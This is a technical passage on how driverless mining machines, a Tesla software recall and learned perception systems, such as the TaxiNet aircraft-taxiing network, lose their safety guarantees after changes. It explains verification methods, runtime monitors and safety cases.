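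Wilpinjong was partly an ordinary workplace accident, caused by poor communication and a missing bank, and people also reverse bulldozers into things. But a driver in the cab might have looked back and seen the excavator. Taking the driver out removed this protection, which probably nobody had ever written down. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline that followed the collision, warns in a related context that operators who no longer sit in a machine lose the sight, sound, touch and smell of what is happening to it.

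Learning could restore some of this. The bulldozer already had a rear-facing camera on its roof, but only people watched its pictures. A network that recognised excavators in them could have stopped the bulldozer before it reached the slot's end. Its reliability would depend on which machines appeared in its training pictures. If those showed only the larger excavators, buying a smaller model for efficiency would make the detector less reliable and so affect safety. Dust, darkness or a new paint colour might have the same effect.

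Better detection would not have solved every problem. The haul truck recognised the water cart, but too late to avoid the collision. In the recovery incident, however, the trucks could not detect people standing right beside them, which DMIRS lists as a contributory cause.

### Detecting manned machines and keeping them apart

After the collision, Wilpinjong fitted the excavator with equipment that shares its GPS position with the bulldozers. An alert sounds when a bulldozer comes within 25 m of the excavator's centre of rotation, and the bulldozer stops at 20 m or if the excavator enters the bulldozer's active slot. This equipment is a runtime monitor for the assumption that had failed. The 2020 guideline distinguishes proximity detection, which only warns people, from collision avoidance, which acts automatically. The new equipment provides collision avoidance, while the old outer boundary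 only triggered a warning.

The 20 m figure depends on assumptions about both machines. Suppose the bulldozer reverses at 2 m/s, takes one second to respond and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 4 m after the stop signal and ends up 16 m from the excavator's centre. If the excavator's bucket reaches 12 m from the centre, a 4 m gap remains. A larger excavator with a reach of 16 m would leave no gap, even though the equipment would work exactly as before. The bulldozers would again be unable to detect a replacement excavator without the equipment.

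The mine also began requiring manned machines to stay at least two slots away from an active slot. The zone had 30 slots over about 300 m, so two slots are about 20 m if all are equally wide. Everyone who enters the zone must carry a device that can stop all driverless bulldozers within 400 m. Staff now check before work that the geofences, the proximity system and the stop system are all active.

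With these measures in place, the mine no longer needs earth banks in the zone. This removes a barrier that had failed, but it leaves the two-slot rule, which people have to remember to follow, as the main separation that does not depend on electronics. Anyone nearby can see when a bank is missing, while a broken position sensor may go unnoticed. If the bulldozers no longer break through the banks so often, they would be worth keeping where the layout allows. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists separation and collision avoidance as two distinct critical controls for autonomous and manned equipment, alongside the design of roads and work areas, suitable autonomous systems, and effective isolation of energy.

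### Controlling changes to the site

These measures deal with the last accident, but to catch the next change in time, a mine needs a procedure that connects changes to the assumptions they affect. The Western Australian code recommends that mines approve changes to a system's design or settings in advance, log them and test the system afterwards. It also recommends that planners manage changes to mine layouts and consider separate roads for light vehicles. The code dates from 2015 and was still available on WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* page in February 2025. Following it at the turning loop would mean that the control system keeps the loop closed until someone on the ground confirms that the signs are up and the drivers know.

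The 2020 guideline extends change management to hardware, software, maintenance and repair. It warns that mines may be tempted to use autonomous machines more widely without reassessing the risks, and that this will weaken existing protections. Wilpinjong's growth from one bulldozer to four is an example. With each addition, one operator had to attend to more machines and one earth bank had to serve them, but the change is easy to regard as routine because the equipment already worked.

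ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), the international standard also known as ISO 17757, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines and their associated systems and infrastructure. It includes guidance on safe use in "defined functional environments" over the life of the machine. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in 2024, so it is still current. Including infrastructure makes sense given these incidents, in which a wireless trailer, a road sign and a heap of earth all affected safety.

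A defined environment is only useful after a change if someone has recorded it in enough detail to compare with the site. For Wilpinjong, one entry could read "every machine in the zone transmits its position to the bulldozers". It should name who checks this and what requires a new check, such as a different excavator, a damaged sensor or another bulldozer. Nobody would have known from an entry like "the zone is adequately controlled" to reconsider it when the mine bought a smaller excavator.

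Software will probably make such changes more frequent. *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (Power Progress, 2026) reports that Komatsu put its 1,000th very large autonomous truck into service in April and plans machines that keep evolving and adapt to conditions at each site. If an update lets a truck take a corner faster, the mine has to recheck the road, signs and speed limits there, even though the site itself hasn't changed.

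## A car software update that disturbed the timing of its neural networks

In October 2021, Tesla released a software update after which some cars could apply their emergency brakes when no collision was imminent. Unlike the mining machines, the cars had learned components, namely neural networks that interpret video. But according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, a communication fault between two computer chips made the networks run irregularly.

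### The recall

Tesla sent out update 2021.36.5.2 late on Saturday 23 October to drivers with early access to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. One of the car's two chips sleeps to save power in Sentry Mode, which monitors the surroundings of a parked car, and in Summon Standby Mode. When the car woke from either mode, the chips could lose contact, and the video networks on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently than expected. If other vehicles were nearby, the car could calculate negative velocities for them, which could trigger false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. A driver behind might then run into the car.

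Customers began reporting the problem on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or both. By evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a corrected release. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a formal recall.

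Tesla first counted 11,704 cars, and all but 17 had the corrected software by 29 October. The amended report of 22 December raised the count to 11,728 cars, all of which had the corrected software by 12 November. By 27 October, Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

The corrected release fixed the communication between the chips. The reports do not attribute the problem to the networks' training or mention any change to the networks. The chips run the networks and do not receive their results, so this was not strictly a downstream change. But the networks depended on the chips as a controller depends on its motors, and the effects spread downstream to the brakes.

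### The assumptions between the chips and the brakes

Tesla's reports do not list the assumptions that failed, but we can infer them from the fault. The software relied on the chips reconnecting whenever one of them woke up, so that the networks would run at regular intervals. A network's accuracy figure normally measures only its answers to individual pictures, not when they arrive. Engineers who test a network on recordings may not notice a timing problem, because the test program waits for each answer. Partitioning can stop other programs from taking the network's processor time, but it cannot make a chip reconnect.

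The software that calculates velocities also needs fresh data, or at least the age of the data. Tesla does not explain how irregular runs led to negative velocities, but a simple example shows one way they could. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s behind a truck travelling at 20 m/s. A network measures the distance every 50 milliseconds, and other software divides the change in distance by 50 milliseconds to get the closing speed. The network measures 40 m, then stalls and delivers its next result 450 milliseconds later. The distance has fallen by 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 m, to 37.75 m. If the software still divides by 50 milliseconds, it gets a closing speed of 45 m/s instead of 5 m/s. The truck then seems to be coming towards the car at 20 m/s, with a collision 0.84 seconds away.

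Both of the network's measurements were correct. If each result had included the time the camera took the picture, the software could have divided by 0.45 seconds and calculated the right speed. Zheng and colleagues propose that contracts specify how long a value is valid, which addresses this kind of problem.

The last assumption is that the braking function can tolerate whatever errors remain. Engineers could make it wait until three results in a row indicate a collision. It would then ignore a single false speed, but real emergency braking would start 100 milliseconds later, and a car moving at 25 m/s would travel another 2.5 m in that time. If the network stalled before every result, all three results would contain the same error, so waiting for three would not filter it out.

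A runtime monitor could check the age of each result, but its designers would still have to decide what the car should do when a result is too old. The heavy wheeled robot shuts down when its error grows too large, but an unnecessary stop on a busy road is dangerous. Switching off emergency braking, as Tesla did that Sunday, leaves the driver without it in a real emergency.

### How far missed deadlines can move a machine

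Engineers traditionally require a control program to meet every deadline. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, argue that this is increasingly difficult to guarantee on modern hardware. They instead calculate the greatest distance that missed deadlines can push a machine from the path it would otherwise take. The machine is safe if this deviation stays below a chosen limit for every permitted pattern of missed deadlines.

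One example from Xu and colleagues is a model racing car with a controller that calculates a new steering command every 20 milliseconds. If the controller misses a deadline, the car receives a command of zero for that cycle. The car moves 13 cm per cycle, so if its heading is wrong by 0.05 radians, it drifts 6.5 mm sideways in a cycle without correction. They set the limit on the deviation at 0.01. If the controller never misses more than one deadline in a row, they calculate a deviation of at most 0.0070, which is safe. If it can miss two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169, and they can no longer show that the car is safe.

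The car is stable in both cases, meaning it eventually returns to its course after a disturbance. An engineer who checked only for stability would therefore accept both.

The number of possible patterns doubles with every cycle, so 100 cycles allow about 10³⁰ patterns before any restriction on consecutive misses. To keep the calculation manageable, Xu and colleagues examine all permitted patterns for 16 cycles, enclose the resulting states in simple shapes, and continue from those shapes. The shapes include some states the car cannot reach, so the true deviation may be smaller than 0.0169.

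A contract can include the assumption that the controller never misses more than one deadline in a row. A runtime monitor can check this by counting consecutive misses, and engineers can check it again after an update. The acceptable deviation also depends on the surroundings, since a delay that is safe in an open space can be unsafe near an obstacle.

Xu and colleagues study estimation errors in a separate simulation of a model car that has to stop. A small network on the car estimates the car's state in 20 milliseconds with an error of about 43%. A larger network on a remote computer has an error of about 21% but takes 200 milliseconds, including transmission. Over 500 runs for each design, the average deviation score (lower is better) was 113.57 with the small network, 41.04 with the large one and 27.38 when the controller combined the two.

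They then varied the delays and error levels. In one comparison, where lower scores were better, the remote network answered in 20 milliseconds and scored 21.36 when used alone, compared with 24.23 for the combination. When the delay increased to 40 milliseconds, the remote network was as accurate as before, but its score doubled to 42.66, while the combination's rose only to 24.85.

Safety guarantees also rest on assumptions about memory and processing power. In a simulated race, Xu and colleagues used three networks to estimate the track's width, the car's sideways position and its orientation. The car stayed closer to its ideal path with a large network for width and small ones for position and orientation than with the reverse, even though the reverse needed more computing resources. An update that shrinks one network to make room for another could therefore make the car less safe, even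 if the total size stays the same.

These methods would not fully cover the Tesla fault. The stopping simulation includes delays and estimation errors but treats them as independent, whereas in the Tesla cars irregular timing caused the errors. Xu and colleagues describe the combined effect of several imperfections as an open problem. Most of their methods also require a linear model of the machine, in which doubling every input doubles the response.

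### Judging an uncertainty estimate by the decisions made from it

Many networks output an estimate of their certainty, which a braking function could use to ignore doubtful results. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* that such an estimate is meaningful only in relation to what the rest of the system does with it.

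They start from a requirement on the whole system, that the probability of a bad outcome stay below a limit α. They then divide the network's behaviour into categories l, such as how far its stated confidence differs from how often it is right. The requirement becomes

Σ P(bad outcome | l) · P(l) < α.

The first factor describes how the downstream software copes with each category of network behaviour, and P(l) describes how often that category occurs. Engineers can measure the first factor and work out which values of P(l) are acceptable.

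Suppose α is 10% and the network's confidence is either well calibrated or badly calibrated. With one version of the downstream software, the probability of a bad outcome is 5% in the first case and 20% in the second. If the network is badly calibrated 25% of the time, the overall probability is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%, which meets the requirement. If an update installs simpler software with probabilities of 2% and 60%, the overall probability for the same network rises to 16.5%, which fails the requirement even though the new software does better whenever the confidence is well calibrated.

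Deglurkar and colleagues found a similar difference in a system that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway. A network detects possible vehicles in camera images and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker then combines the detections over time to calculate the probability that a vehicle is really there. The simplest tracker uses only the current confidence p at each step and converts it to the odds p/(1−p). Two others use the average and variation of recent confidences. In data from 12 landing scenarios, the simplest tracker was the most sensitive to badly calibrated confidence.

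Errors in the network's confidence can build up across images. If the network reports a confidence of 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time, the tracker uses odds of 4 when it should use 1.5. If the tracker starts from even odds and multiplies by 4 for each of five images, it calculates a probability of 99.9% instead of 88%.

They also tested a driving system that keeps further away from a nearby vehicle when its prediction of that vehicle's movement is less certain. They calculated the uncertainty from the same prediction network in two ways, using either the spread of the most likely prediction or how evenly the network divides probability among its predictions. The table shows the resulting costs, multiplied by 100, relative to a system given the other vehicle's future path. Lower values are better.

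| Uncertainty measure | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of the most likely prediction | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Division among predictions | 2.90 | −2.63 |

The safety cost depends only on the distance to other vehicles, while the overall cost also includes reaching the goal and staying in the lane. Neither measure is better for both purposes, so engineers cannot choose between them by looking at the network alone.

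The method assumes that each part always responds the same way to the same input, which isn't true of a network that runs irregularly after waking up. It also assumes that the system's decisions do not affect its later inputs, but a car's inputs change when it brakes. Deglurkar and colleagues leave such closed-loop systems to future work.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply a related idea while the car is running. They calculate in advance how uncertain the network's estimates are, then use a measure of risk to choose which of the possible states the controller should act on. In simulations of adaptive cruise control, this preserved safety in 73% of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed. The choice would be harder for false emergency braking, because a rule that always assumed the nearest possible vehicle would prevent some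 collisions with vehicles ahead but could cause more unnecessary stops.

### Would testing the complete release have been enough?

Testing the complete release on the car's own hardware can reveal faults like this one, which tests of the networks alone would probably miss. Tesla's reports do not describe the tests it ran before the release. Its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably by Sunday evening, so a single test would have found it if the car had entered a mode in which one chip slept, woken up, and then encountered other vehicles. A test procedure that restarts the computer before every drive would never include this sequence, however many kilometres the cars covered.

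Ordinary test driving can also miss a rare fault. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If each car had a 1 in 300 chance of showing the fault over those two days, a fleet of 20 test cars used in the same way would have had a (299/300)²⁰, or about 94%, chance of missing it. Tesla would have needed about 900 cars for a 95% chance of seeing it. The true rate may have been higher, because some drivers probably did not report false warnings and Tesla disabled the functions on affected cars within hours.

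Engineers can instead test sequences deliberately. A car that can switch between any two of its five power modes has 20 possible switches, which engineers could easily test. But it has 320 possible sequences of three switches and more than 20,000 of six, even if the traffic and temperature stay the same. A model checker, like the one used for the strawberry robot, could explore far more sequences, but its model would have to include the possibility that the chips fail to reconnect.

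The overnight tests of the corrected release had the same limitation. They showed that the known sequence no longer caused false braking, but not that every other sequence was safe. A written assumption such as "the networks deliver a result every 50 milliseconds, including after waking" would have given engineers something specific to measure in both releases, without needing other vehicles nearby or waiting for a car to brake.

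## Aircraft taxiing by camera: working out what the vision network must deliver

Engineers can sometimes calculate what the rest of a machine needs from a neural network rather than rely on judgement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The method models everything except the network, then computes the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. When the controller changes, engineers can repeat the computation and compare the new condition with the old one.

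The network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. It uses each picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which changes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

### Computing the weakest assumption

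A direct proof would have to cover the network, the camera and every kind of light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they divide the system into M₁, which consists of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, which consists of the camera and the network. They model M₁ as a labelled transition system, which is a finite set of states connected by arrows labelled with events. The two parts exchange only two kinds of event. M₁ produces the aircraft's actual position and heading, and M₂ returns an estimate of them.

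The weakest assumption A is the condition for which

M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ and M₂ together are safe.

A network is certain to keep the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies A, so any stricter condition would reject some networks that are good enough. The computation has five steps.

1. Check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. Any accident found here comes from the controller or the aircraft, and engineers have to fix it first.
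2. Allow the network to output anything at any time, and add an error state that the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error state without another estimate in between, count that state as an error too, because no network could prevent the accident from there.
4. Merge the states that the chosen events cannot tell apart. If one member of a merged state is an error, the whole merged state is an error.
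5. Permit every sequence that M₁ can never produce, then delete the error state. The remaining transition system is the assumption.

With A in hand, the assume-guarantee rule reduces the safety of the whole system to the question of whether the network satisfies A.

### A version small enough to work by hand

The smallest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, with the centre band reaching 2.7 m to either side of the line. It classes the aircraft's heading as straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise as left or right. Together these give nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to them as follows.

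| Estimated band | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. If it turns while pointing straight, it moves one band over and ends up pointing in the direction of the turn. If it already points to one side, going straight moves it one band further to that side, turning back straightens it within the same band, and turning further the same way takes its heading past 35 degrees.

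When an aircraft is in the right band and points right, only a left turn is safe, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and a right turn would exceed the angle limit. The controller turns left for three estimates: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The network must therefore output one of these. The first two are wrong but harmless, because they lead to the same command as the correct one.

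The next table shows the results of the same reasoning for every state the aircraft can reach. Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 pictures. When the aircraft was in the right-hand band, for example, TaxiNet reported that band in 60.2% of cases and the centre in 39.8%. Multiplying the rates for position and heading, as their probabilistic model does, gives the last column.

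| Actual state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of 9 | How often TaxiNet gives an unacceptable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all | 9 | never |
| Centre, left | straight, right | 6 | 0.2% |
| Centre, right | straight, left | 6 | 10.4% |
| Left band, straight | straight, right | 6 | 1.4% |
| Left band, left | right | 3 | 2.9% |
| Right band, straight | straight, left | 6 | 12.1% |
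| Right band, right | left | 3 | 25.7% |

An accuracy figure would not show this pattern. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet reports the wrong heading in about a third of the pictures, but a single mistake there cannot cause an accident. It matters much more that the network is poor at recognising when the aircraft points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose testing and training networks against lists of acceptable estimates like these, and their industrial partner uses the lists to help work out the network's requirements.

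### The monitor

The aircraft's actual position is not available during operation, because the system relies on the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to estimates, and use it as a runtime monitor. The monitor begins with the known starting position and calculates where each command should have taken the aircraft. If the next estimate would trigger an unsafe command from that position, the system aborts.

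For three bands, this monitor has seven states, one for each row of the last table. The computation took 0.08 seconds on a laptop, and M₁ had 99 states. With 101 bands, M₁ had 92,709 states and the computation took 82 seconds, but the assumption had only 301 states. The published assumption sizes all equal 3n − 2 for n bands, which is also the number of band and heading combinations the aircraft can reach if the finer models follow the same rules. Engineers could repeat a computation of this size for every software release.

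Păsăreanu and colleagues then used a probabilistic model checker to confirm that the aircraft with the monitor never violates either safety property. The check uses the same rules of motion as the assumption, so it shows that the algorithm works but not that the rules describe a real aircraft.

They also calculated how often the monitor would intervene. For two versions of the network, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the run became longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. With the error rates in the table, the monitor would abort after about 15 estimates on average, so the aircraft would be safe but would hardly get anywhere. The three-band model exaggerates the problem, because one wrong turn takes the aircraft from the centre to an outer band, but the example still shows that even the weakest possible assumption can be too strict for the network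 that has to meet it.

Engineers could relax the assumption in two ways without improving the network. The first is to give the monitor the actual position from another sensor. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that an assumption over more kinds of event is never more restrictive than one over fewer, and may be less restrictive. Engineers could also change the controller.

### What a new controller does to the old evidence

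A requirement such as "for an aircraft in the right band that points right, output one of these three estimates" concerns only pictures and outputs, regardless of which controller was steering. Engineers can therefore use such requirements to compare an old controller with a new one. If every list of acceptable estimates under the new controller contains the whole old list, the assumption about the network has become weaker and the old evidence still suffices. If some lists have lost entries, engineers need new evidence for the corresponding states. They also need evidence for states that only the new controller can reach, because the old assumption required nothing there.

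The study analyses a single controller. The three modifications below are invented, but they use its model and its error rates.

Two of the nine estimates can never be correct in this model, because the aircraft cannot reach the left band pointing right or the right band pointing left. The old controller goes straight when it receives either of them, while the new controller stops the aircraft and waits for another picture. If stopping is safe everywhere, both estimates become acceptable in every state. The lists of acceptable estimates for the two most dangerous states grow from three entries to five, and no list shrinks. The new controller therefore needs a weaker assumption about the network, and any network that was good enough for the old controller is good enough for the new one. In the right band pointing right, TaxiNet's rate of unacceptable estimates falls from 25.7% to 19.3% with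 no change to the network.

**A stronger assumption.** New software issues a command only at every second step and holds it for both steps. With perfect estimates, the aircraft still goes straight down the centre line, but any turn from the centre now lasts two steps and exceeds 35 degrees. In the starting state, the network must therefore output one of the three estimates that make the controller go straight. Previously all nine estimates were acceptable there, so the old evidence did not have to cover this state. TaxiNet outputs a wrong estimate in 34% of pictures, so the monitor would stop the aircraft after about three estimates on average. Making the turn gentler would probably be a better remedy than searching for a network that never makes this mistake.

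To avoid unnecessary steering, a new controller goes straight when it receives the estimate "right, pointing straight", where the old one turned left. This changes the assumption about the network. The estimate is now acceptable in two more states, such as when the aircraft is in the centre and points left, but it is no longer acceptable when the aircraft is in the right band and points right. In that state, TaxiNet's rate of unacceptable estimates rises from 25.7% to 48.4%. Only that state requires new evidence about the network, and the old evidence still covers the other six.

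In the last two cases, the engineers can produce new evidence without new pictures if they have kept the labelled pictures and the network's outputs, because they can score these again against the new lists. They could not do this with a record that contains only "the network met its requirement".

The monitor, however, needs replacing in all three cases, even when the assumption has become weaker. It infers the aircraft's position from the commands, so it contains a copy of the controller's table. With the controller that can stop, the old monitor would infer a new position while the aircraft was standing still.

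The procedure also covers changes to the aircraft, since its motion is part of M₁. Larger tyres or a more sensitive nose wheel would change the rules of motion, and engineers would recompute the assumption in the same way.

### Where the model and the aircraft differ

The proof depends on those rules being accurate. The model allows an aircraft in the right band that points straight to go straight forever, but "straight" includes a heading 10 degrees to the right. An aircraft with that heading, 7 m from the centre line, has 1 m left and moves 0.18 m sideways for every metre forward. It leaves the taxiway after less than 6 m, even though the network has output only acceptable estimates. Dividing the taxiway into finer bands would not remove this error, because the three headings would stay the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe they can extend the method to hybrid automata, which combine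 continuous motion with sudden switches, and that would be the proper remedy.

The monitor relies on the model even more heavily, because the model is its only source of information about the aircraft's position. If the aircraft starts in the right band, the monitor still places it in the centre and accepts a right turn. If the tyres slip and a left turn at the edge has no effect, the monitor still records a successful turn. Engineers also cannot simply set the monitor's starting state to unknown. An aircraft in the right band pointing right needs a left turn, and one in the left band pointing left needs a right turn, so if both are possible, no estimate is safe and the computation would correctly return an assumption that forbids everything.

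### Error rates that depend on the light

If a network cannot meet its assumption every time, engineers may still want to know how likely an accident is. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate this for TaxiNet with five bands and three headings. They sort the pictures into bright and dark ones and count, for each actual state s, how often the network gives each estimate y. The resulting share α(s, y) describes the camera and network together. The probability that the aircraft moves from s to s′ in one step is then

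P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over the estimates y whose command takes the aircraft from s to s′.

The controller affects only which estimates enter the sum. After a controller update, engineers can calculate new probabilities from the same counts.

TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. In the dark, when the aircraft was in the centre and pointed straight, the network classified it as pointing left 621 times and straight 499 times. The table shows the worst-case probability of an accident within 40 steps when the light may change after 20 steps. The worst case is taken over all starting conditions in which the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%.

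| Light | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the pictures, as earlier work on TaxiNet did. An airport that relied on it would overestimate the risk in bright light tenfold and greatly underestimate the risk in the dark. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute figures too literally because their model of the aircraft is so simple, but the difference between light and dark is large enough to take seriously.

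To combine periods efficiently, they summarise each one by a vector b, which contains the probability of an accident from every starting state, and a matrix A, which describes where the aircraft ends up if it has no accident. Two periods in succession have the accident probabilities b₁ + A₁b₂, because only an aircraft that survived the first period can have an accident in the second. If nobody knows how the light will change, they use a bound. Suppose that, from any starting state in a certain range, every period, bright or dark, has an accident probability of at most ε and always leaves a surviving aircraft within that range. Then the accident probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone, ε can be 1%, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark, they obtained ε = 30.6%, which gives a bound of 84% after five periods, correct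 but too high to help anyone decide whether to operate the aircraft.

Separating bright from dark captures one reason why errors come in runs. Within each period, the model still treats every picture as a new draw, which can badly underestimate the risk. In the three-band model, TaxiNet reports "centre, pointing left" for 29% of the pictures in which the aircraft is in the centre and points straight. The controller then turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right band, pointing right. If the next estimate is a new draw, it has a 25.7% chance of being unacceptable, so the probability of an accident from this sequence is about 7.5%. But a shadow along the taxiway might cause the same error twice. The controller would then turn right again and exceed 35 degrees, and the probability of an accident would be 29%. The weakest assumption avoids this problem because it covers every sequence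 of estimates, whatever caused them. Under it, the monitor would stop the aircraft at the second wrong estimate.

Reusing old counts after a controller update also has limits, because a controller that keeps the aircraft close to the line provides few pictures of the edges. If a state appears in only 30 pictures and the network gets them all right, its true error rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures without an error. Suppose an aircraft spends 1% of its time in a state where the network is wrong in 25% of pictures. If a new controller raises that share to 10%, errors from that state become ten times as frequent, even though α is the same. Recalculating P accounts for this, provided that α is accurate.

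How likely each estimate is in a given state may change with the controller, because each state covers a range of positions. If the old controller usually kept to the inner part of a band and the new one follows the outer part, the network receives different pictures for the same state in the model. Watson and colleagues assume that the light and the state fully determine how likely each estimate is, and they name continuous models as future work.

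### Combining tests with proofs

Engineers usually have better evidence about some parts of a machine than others. They may be able to prove a property of the controller, but only test the network and rely on the sensor manufacturer's claims for the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines all three kinds of evidence into one bound for the whole system. Each contract has a lower limit p on the probability that it holds and a confidence c in that limit. A computer-checked proof gives p = 1. Tests in simulation give a statistical limit; for instance, 1,000 runs without a failure give p = 99.3% at c = 99.9%. The engineer enters both numbers for manufacturers' claims.

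If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1,

with a confidence of c₁c₂. The formula adds the two probabilities of failure, so it remains valid if both contracts tend to fail at the same moments. The multiplication of the confidences does require the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If both come from a simulator that makes rain too transparent, they may be wrong together.

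Vin and colleagues applied the tool to emergency braking with a radar, a laser and a camera. The software uses the median of the three measured distances. If two are accurate, the median is too, because it is one of those two or lies between them. The manufacturers guarantee the radar for wide vehicles and the laser for clear air, and both conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes. A proof replaces testing for these scenes, so the tool simulates only the other 65%. After eight hours, it showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from eight hours of testing the complete system. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes with the proof gave a better bound than eight hours without it. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound was 99.81% instead of 99.61%.

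These results are more about the method than about learned components. The simulated camera in the braking example stands in for a learned component, but its output is the true distance plus a little random noise. The bounds also apply only to the simulation, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference from the real world to future work.

They expect the greatest benefit when a system changes, because engineers would have to test or verify only the components that changed. This is right for a proof that covers every possible run, but their theorem does not establish it for test results in a closed loop. The theorem combines probabilities over the same distribution of runs, and that distribution depends on all the components. In the braking example, the brakes achieve the required deceleration with an assumed probability of 99%. If weaker brakes lowered this to 97%, the formula would reduce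 the overall bound from 94.59% to 92.59% without another simulation. But a car with weaker brakes gets closer to the vehicle in front, so its camera records more scenes at short range than the tests contained, and the old figure for the sensors is no longer a proven limit. To keep a proven limit when the brakes change, the engineer would need a separate one for each range of distances, much like the separate error rates for each state of the aircraft.

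### Monitoring assumptions that may no longer hold

A guarantee for an aircraft model is of little use if the tyres are slipping, so it helps to check during operation whether the model still fits. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build monitors to do this in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They first verify a machine with a neural-network controller under explicit assumptions. A monitor for each assumption then estimates the probability that the assumption holds. These estimates should be well calibrated, so that assumptions given a probability of 0.8 hold about 80% of the time. A composition function combines the estimates into a confidence that the safety guarantee applies.

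If a guarantee needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the confidences in them is to multiply. With 0.9 for each, the result is 0.81. This is exact if the assumptions fail independently, but too cautious if a shared cause makes them always fail together, in which case the true value is 0.9. When only one of two redundant sensors has to work, assuming independence can instead give too high a value. It gives 0.99, but a shared cause such as fog can reduce the true value to 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the product's calibration error for two monitors if the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known.

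In one of their tests, a simulated underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline while staying between 10 and 50 m from it. In a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck and limit how sharply the vehicle turned, which is a downstream change. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were within the verified range. The other compared the last four measurements with the model of the vehicle's motion. In a second test, a simulated car had to climb a hill that was sometimes steeper than the verified model allowed.

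The table shows how well each monitor separated safe moments from unsafe ones. A value of 1 would be perfect, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Car on a hill |
|---|---|---|
| State or starting conditions | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fit of the motion model | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product of both | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The assumptions were also worth monitoring, because when they failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car 18%. If assumptions are so strict that a machine usually stays safe after they fail, monitors like these mostly produce false alarms.

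A monitor for the motion model would help the taxiing system, whose existing monitor cannot detect that the aircraft has failed to turn. But the underwater results suggest that a few measurements are often not enough to reveal a changed actuator. The new monitor would also need a source other than TaxiNet, such as a gyroscope, to distinguish a slipping tyre from a wrong estimate.

Engineers can make the combined confidence more cautious by penalising overconfidence when they calibrate the monitors. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence, which had reached 18 percentage points in the worst range. But the average calibration error rose from 11 to 31 points, so the vehicle would often switch to a fallback controller when its guarantee still applied. For the car, the penalty barely reduced the overconfidence, because the motion model's monitor became more cautious on average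 but less so when its confidence was above 90%.

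## Keeping a safety case valid when a robot is updated

The proofs, tests and monitors for the taxiing aircraft each support one statement about the machine. Engineers combine such statements in a safety case to show that a whole machine is acceptably safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. A safety case can therefore become invalid when the application, the environment or the machine changes.

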